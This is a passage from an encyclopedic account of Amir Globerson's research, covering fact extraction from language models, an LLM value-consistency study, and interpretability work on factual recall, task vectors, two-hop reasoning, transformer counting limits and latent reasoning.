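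The procedure starts from one entity, such as a person. It prompts the model for the relations that apply to that entity, such as birthplace or employer, and then for the answer to each. The answers become new entities to query, which builds a growing network of facts. Rewording the questions brings out facts that a single wording would miss. The prompts also include examples in which the right response is "don't know", to make invented answers less likely. In tests that started from dozens of entities, between 82 and 92 per cent of the extracted facts were correct.

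This can show what a model will output as fact, but not where the fact is stored or how the model retrieves it. Geva was already working on those two questions. *Debugging Transformer Language Models Inside Out*, the abstract of an invited talk by Geva, describes how the output of each MLP sublayer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each text position on its own, breaks down into many small updates to the model's prediction. The updates often promote words that share a recognisable theme. Ram and colleagues cited this research as a precedent for reading vectors as words, and they thanked Geva for feedback in the published version of their paper.

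The crawling paper seems to be the first that Geva and Globerson wrote together. How they met is undocumented, but Berant is a likely link because he had co-written papers with each of them by 2021, as had Omer Levy, another Tel Aviv researcher.

Their study of how language models recall facts followed within months. Synced's *Google & TAU Explore How Transformer-Based LLMs Extract Knowledge From Their Parameters* (2023), from 2 May, attributes it to a team from Google DeepMind, Google Research and Tel Aviv University. Globerson held posts at both Google and the university. Later that year he, Geva and Roee Hendel published a paper on in-context learning. CORDIS's *Deep Learning for Holistic Inference* lists it among the publications of HOLI, so a grant for interpreting images and text also supported research on interpreting the models themselves.

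Globerson seems to have changed subject gradually. Scene graphs, question answering and fact extraction all deal with entities and their relations, and he had been studying why neural networks work since at least 2017. He may also have simply followed the field, since many researchers turned to language models in these years.

### Public statements

Globerson's public comments on AI are optimistic and fairly general. In Tel Aviv University's *Exploring New Frontiers in AI* (24 February 2022), he called building machines that can carry out human-like tasks a "holy grail" for scientists. He expected AI to change almost every part of daily life and gave housework, health care, driving and the prediction of natural disasters as examples. He also argued that applying AI to real problems requires engineers, statisticians and computer scientists to work with people in law, medicine, psychology,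 economics and the humanities.

He was then on the academic management team of the university's new AI centre, which the article promotes, so these remarks are partly a case for the centre's work. In Tel Aviv University's longer version of the article, the law professor Niva Elkin-Koren, not Globerson, warns that AI without sufficient safeguards could harm democracy and civil rights.

He spoke about his own research in CORDIS's *Advancing AI's ability to derive meaning from text and images*, an undated article that looks back on HOLI and so probably appeared in 2025 or later. He said that his team had built models that represent the parts of a scene explicitly and let those parts interact. He also said that the way such models learn helps them generalise, which is the theme of several of his theorems. He added that the project's key themes were "still largely open". In context, he meant the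 problem of how AI can form a coherent understanding of images, video and text, and he was confident that HOLI's ideas would help solve it.

In 2024 he gave an invited talk at a workshop on the mathematical and empirical understanding of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. He does not appear to have discussed AI risk, safety or alignment in any talk or interview in English or Hebrew.

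### Do language models have consistent values?

One of his papers, *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), reports an experiment on how models answer questions about values, a topic close to alignment. Naama Rozen, Liat Bezalel, Gal Elidan, Globerson and Ella Daniel presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. It is not a statement of what Globerson thinks models' values are or should be.

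The experiment uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as power, tradition, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Surveys in many countries have found that people rank the values in a similar order on average, and that the values are related to one another. For example, someone who cares more than most people about power is likely to care less about universalism. Rozen and colleagues gave language models a questionnaire from this research and checked the answers for both patterns.

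If a model answered the questionnaire a hundred times, with each answer varying at random around the human average, its average ranking would be right. But its scores for power would be unrelated to its scores for universalism, so none of the hundred sets of answers would resemble a person's.

The models reproduced the human ranking under every kind of prompt. The relations between values depended much more on the prompt, and Rozen and colleagues concluded that a language model cannot be treated as an individual with one coherent set of priorities. Prompts that gave the model a personality improved the match with human data to varying degrees. The match was strongest when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who considers one particular value important. The prompt did not mention the other values, yet the model's answers about them shifted in roughly the way a person's would. With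 suitable prompts, one model can therefore imitate a population of people who each have different but coherent values. Rozen and colleagues suggest that models may learn these patterns from their training text or from later fine-tuning.

Coherent answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of anything about a model beyond how it answers questionnaires. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, concludes that the value profiles they produce depend heavily on context and that models tend to give socially desirable answers. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) calls the evidence on consistency still mixed. It also points out that earlier studies of value prompts, including this one, had not examined whether a model prompted to hold certain values then behaves accordingly.

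## What did the studies of language model internals find?

Starting in 2023, Globerson and his co-authors tried to trace how a language model gets from a prompt to an answer. They studied how a model recalls a single fact, how it picks up a task from examples, and how it answers a question that needs two facts. In later papers, they studied what transformers, the networks behind current language models, can compute at all, and how to make them reason with less computation.

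### Inside a transformer layer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, then passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, the hidden representation, and the layer changes this by adding two updates:

x_new = x_old + a + m

The attention sublayer produces *a*, which brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP sublayer produces *m* and works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden representation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Information elsewhere in the prompt can therefore affect the prediction only if attention carries it to the final position.

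The attention part of a layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every available position a score, and a position's weight is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all those positions. The head then adds up information from the positions in proportion to their weights. In attention knockout, a researcher sets one score to minus infinity, which makes that weight zero, so the head takes no information from that position. If the prediction gets worse, it depended on that information.

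### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings, Globerson and Katja Filippova of Google DeepMind applied this method to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They describe three steps. First, early MLP sublayers add many associations with Beats Music to the representation of the name's last token. Then information about the relation, ownership, reaches the final position. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts "Apple" from the associations and moves it to the final position.

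Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 1,209 prompts, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, on 1,199. Each model had completed all of its prompts correctly. They blocked attention from the final position to the subject over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and repeated this with windows throughout each model. In the middle and upper layers, the block cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this drop occurred at lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject, and this held for different word orders.

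To see what the subject's representation contained, they read it as a list of words, much as Ram and colleagues had done with retrieval vectors. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top fifty tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the updates from early MLP sublayers at the subject's position, across ten consecutive layers, lowered the share in GPT-2 by about 88 per cent. Cancelling attention updates lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

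For the last step, they read each attention update to the final position in the same way and checked whether its top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, an attention update matched the answer in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, and an MLP update did so for 31.3 per cent, with some prompts having both. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's list, so attention does more than copy the top entry. In 30 per cent of these extractions, a head's parameters already linked the subject to the answer. This suggests that attention stores some facts, although most researchers had looked for them in the MLP sublayers.

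Geva and colleagues note that reading a representation as words is only an approximation, especially in early layers. They also note that information may have moved between two positions before the layer where the block begins, which is why they blocked several layers at once. Their sample contains only correct answers, so their findings explain how recall succeeds but provide little information about errors.

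### Does the account hold for other models?

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, accept the first step but describe the extraction differently. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and found that several incomplete contributions add up to the answer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the subject and promote words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the relation and promote countries in general, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Of these words, only "Italy" gets a boost from both kinds of head. A third kind of head does both, and MLP sublayers also promote words that fit the relation.

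The heads that attend to the subject are not very selective. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. This is hard to reconcile with a simple lookup of one fact, but it does not contradict the 68.2 per cent figure, because Geva and colleagues measured the combined output of all the heads in a layer, which can favour the right answer even if no single head does.

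The first step may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models using 100 correctly recalled facts for each. Blocking early MLP sublayers did the most damage in most GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention was central in most Qwen models.

The evidence for this difference is mixed. In a second test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Choe and colleagues corrupted the output of the most influential layer of each type. The measured contribution to recall fell by 84 per cent for the MLP sublayer and only 8 per cent for attention. They think information bypassed the corrupted attention layer. One LLaMA model behaved like Qwen, and one model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. They could not establish the cause.

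GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and both are very small by current standards. The largest models in the 2025 comparison had 14 billion parameters, so this work doesn't establish how today's leading models recall facts. The general picture is still in use, though. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) treats factual recall as one case of a broader operation in which an input triggers associations stored in a network's weights.

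### A task in a single vector

A language model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will probably answer "Yellow". This is in-context learning from two examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model first condenses the examples into a rule and then applies the rule to corn. In their notation, S is the set of examples, x is the new item and T is the model, and the hypothesis is

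T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

Here θ(S) is a single vector, the task vector, which depends on the examples but not on the new item.

To test this, they gave the model the examples followed by a dummy item, "Plum →", and copied the hidden representation of the last arrow at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without the examples and replaced the arrow's representation at that layer with the copy. If the model still answers "Yellow", the copied vector must contain the task.

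They tested seven models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals, antonyms and capital cities. With the transplanted vector, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they reached with examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, their accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent.

This shows that one vector can be enough, but a model that can see the examples might still use them directly. To test this, Hendel and colleagues showed the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. The model capitalised the letter 77 per cent of the time when the examples asked for the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising. It produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time when the examples were of the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms. When the researchers converted the vectors into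 lists of words, some lists included words that described the task but were absent from the prompt, such as "English" for translation from French, though much of the rest was noise.

Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with single-token answers, and they did not explain how a model builds or uses the vector. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that another group found the same phenomenon independently, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of one method. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still calls the mechanism poorly understood and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

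### When the first fact comes too late

Language models often fail at questions that need two lookups, even when they can answer each step correctly on its own. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, a model must find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono, without writing down the intermediate step. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), with Geva and Globerson as senior authors, investigated why models fail at this.

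Globerson and his coauthors built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six LLaMA and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they dropped questions it could answer by a shortcut, such as completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" even though the prompt doesn't mention the singer. They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each half correctly on its own. Each group had between about 170 and 660 questions per model.

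To read the hidden representations, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a representation into a second prompt so that the model describes it in words. If the description names John Lennon, the model has completed the first hop. This happened at the last token of "Imagine" in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly in early layers. Yoko Ono usually appeared in later layers, at the final position of the prompt. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, Lennon appeared at about layer 8 on average and Ono at about layer 17. Attention knockout and two other methods indicated that information passed between the two positions mainly in the middle layers.

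This suggests why the second lookup can fail. Each layer has its own parameters and runs only once, from bottom to top. If the model identifies Lennon late, it may already have passed the layers that store his wife's name. In the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate entity, such as Lennon, appeared at layer 8.9 on average in successful cases and 11.9 in failures. The delay was small in some models, though, and in two of the six the entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

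In a stronger test, called back-patching, Biran and colleagues recorded a representation at a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the recorded representation into an earlier layer at the same position. This gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, this produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers.

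That figure is an upper bound, because Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some successes may be luck. They acknowledge that nobody could use the method in practice without a way to choose the pair in advance, and that letting the model write out its reasoning would work far better if accuracy were the only aim. They also expect that models have other ways of reaching the answer.

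The study found that when the six models answered two-hop questions correctly, MLP sublayers promoted the final answer more often than attention sublayers did in every model. This differs from the earlier account of recall, in which attention played the larger role for single facts in GPT-2.

### What can a transformer compute?

Back-patching raises the possibility that some failures come from the architecture rather than from missing knowledge. Globerson also approached this question through theory. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies one of the simplest tasks, counting how often a given token occurs in a sequence. In "a a b b a c c d a", the answer for "a" is four.

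The difficulty depends on the model's width d (the length of its hidden representations) and the number m of different tokens. If d is at least m, each token can have its own coordinate. Averaging over the nine letters above then gives (4, 2, 2, 1)/9, which contains every letter's share, and an MLP sublayer can read off the count. If m is larger than d, tokens must share coordinates and their counts interfere. If m is at least 2d, some sequences cause an error that grows at least as fast as the square root of their length.

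A narrow model can also count in another way. The last token can attend only to its own copies, so each of c copies gets a weight of 1/c, and an MLP sublayer can turn 1/c back into c. But 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001, and telling such values apart requires an MLP sublayer whose size grows in proportion to the longest sequence.

Yehudai and colleagues proved a firmer limit for the related task of finding the highest count of any token. A one-layer transformer with h heads and p bits of precision must satisfy

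d · h · p ≥ constant × min(m, n)

where n is the sequence length. For deeper networks they proved only that the model must become more sensitive to small changes in its input, by a factor that includes m to the power 1/d. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 that factor is about 1.003, so the size of the vocabulary adds almost nothing to this bound in a realistic model.

The researchers trained small transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64. Errors increased with vocabulary size until the models did no better than random guessing, which happened at larger vocabularies in wider models. Adding layers and attention heads also delayed this failure but did not prevent it. Four pretrained models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters also got worse on longer sequences, although the two trained heavily on code, mathematics or synthetic logic data did much better than the others. The experiments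 did not cover models above 100 billion parameters, and any model that can run code can avoid the problem.

In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that transformers can express very complicated conditions on token counts. The two results are compatible because this one is about which conditions some transformer can express, while the other is about how large a transformer must be as its vocabulary grows.

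Width can also make up for a lack of layers. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that receive a network of n nodes as n tokens, each listing one node's links. Earlier work had shown that a transformer whose width grows more slowly than n can solve many problems about such networks if its depth grows with the logarithm of n. Yehudai and colleagues showed that if the width grows in proportion to n, a fixed number of layers is enough for several of these problems. For example, two layers are enough to determine whether the links form one large ring or two separate ones, because a single token can then hold every link.

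Other problems need more width. For example, a model of fixed depth needs a width of nearly n² to check whether a set of path fragments forms a closed route that uses every link exactly once, assuming a widely accepted conjecture. The proofs assume that the MLP sublayers can compute any function, so they show how much information attention must move, not whether training would find the solution. The practical evidence is modest but encouraging. Among models with about 100,000 parameters each, a one-layer model of width 125 was as accurate as a ten-layer model of width 40 at telling whether a network was connected, and it trained and ran much faster.

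### Thinking while reading

Another remedy is to feed results from a model's later layers back into its early layers. Models usually reason by chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before the answer, and each written token requires another pass through the network. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), including Globerson and Geva, had models do this reasoning while reading the question.

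The model reads the question in chunks of a few tokens. After each chunk, a small added module takes the representations near the top of the stack and writes a short thought in words, such as "10*12=120", or nothing if there is nothing to work out. A second module compresses the thought into a block of numbers, S, which the model adds to the next chunk, X, just after the first layer:

X̃ᵢ = Xᵢ + Sᵢ

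The next chunk then passes through almost the whole network with the earlier result available.

Training such a loop is normally slow because each step depends on the one before. Amos and colleagues supplied the correct thoughts in advance, each matched to the point in the question where it becomes possible, so the model could train on all the chunks at once. They tested the method on small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with speed relative to chain of thought in brackets.

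| Method | School mathematics | Two-hop questions, facts supplied in training | Two-hop questions, facts already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 60.5% (1×) | 54.8% (1×) | 43.1% (1×) |
| Thinking States | 42.2% (2.7×) | 54.9% (1.2×) | 43.1% (1.2×) |
| Immediate answer | 34.1% (5.6×) | 33.5% (1.9×) | 31.9% (2.0×) |

Two earlier methods for reasoning without written steps scored between 29 and 36 per cent on all three tests. The new method did best at tracking a changing state. After training on sequences of at most ten coin flips, a smaller model using this method was right 98 per cent of the time on sequences of up to a hundred flips, compared with 12 per cent for chain of thought.

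The model did less well in mathematics partly because it starts to reason before the question appears. In one problem, a building had 15 floors of 8 units, three quarters of them occupied, and the question at the end was how many units on each floor were empty. The model had worked out the total for the building, 30, and gave that instead of 2. Putting the question first raised overall accuracy from 42.2 to 48.7 per cent. Amos and colleagues made this change only for problems the model had got wrong, so the test could not show whether it would cause mistakes on problems the model had got right.

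Like back-patching, the method feeds results from deep layers into shallow ones, but Amos and colleagues do not present it as a development of that technique. They cite *Hopping Too Late* as evidence that ordinary models already do some reasoning internally, and as a reason to test two-hop questions.

Google Research also lists 2026 work by Globerson on user simulation and on cost-aware training, which accounts for some training examples taking more resources to process than others.
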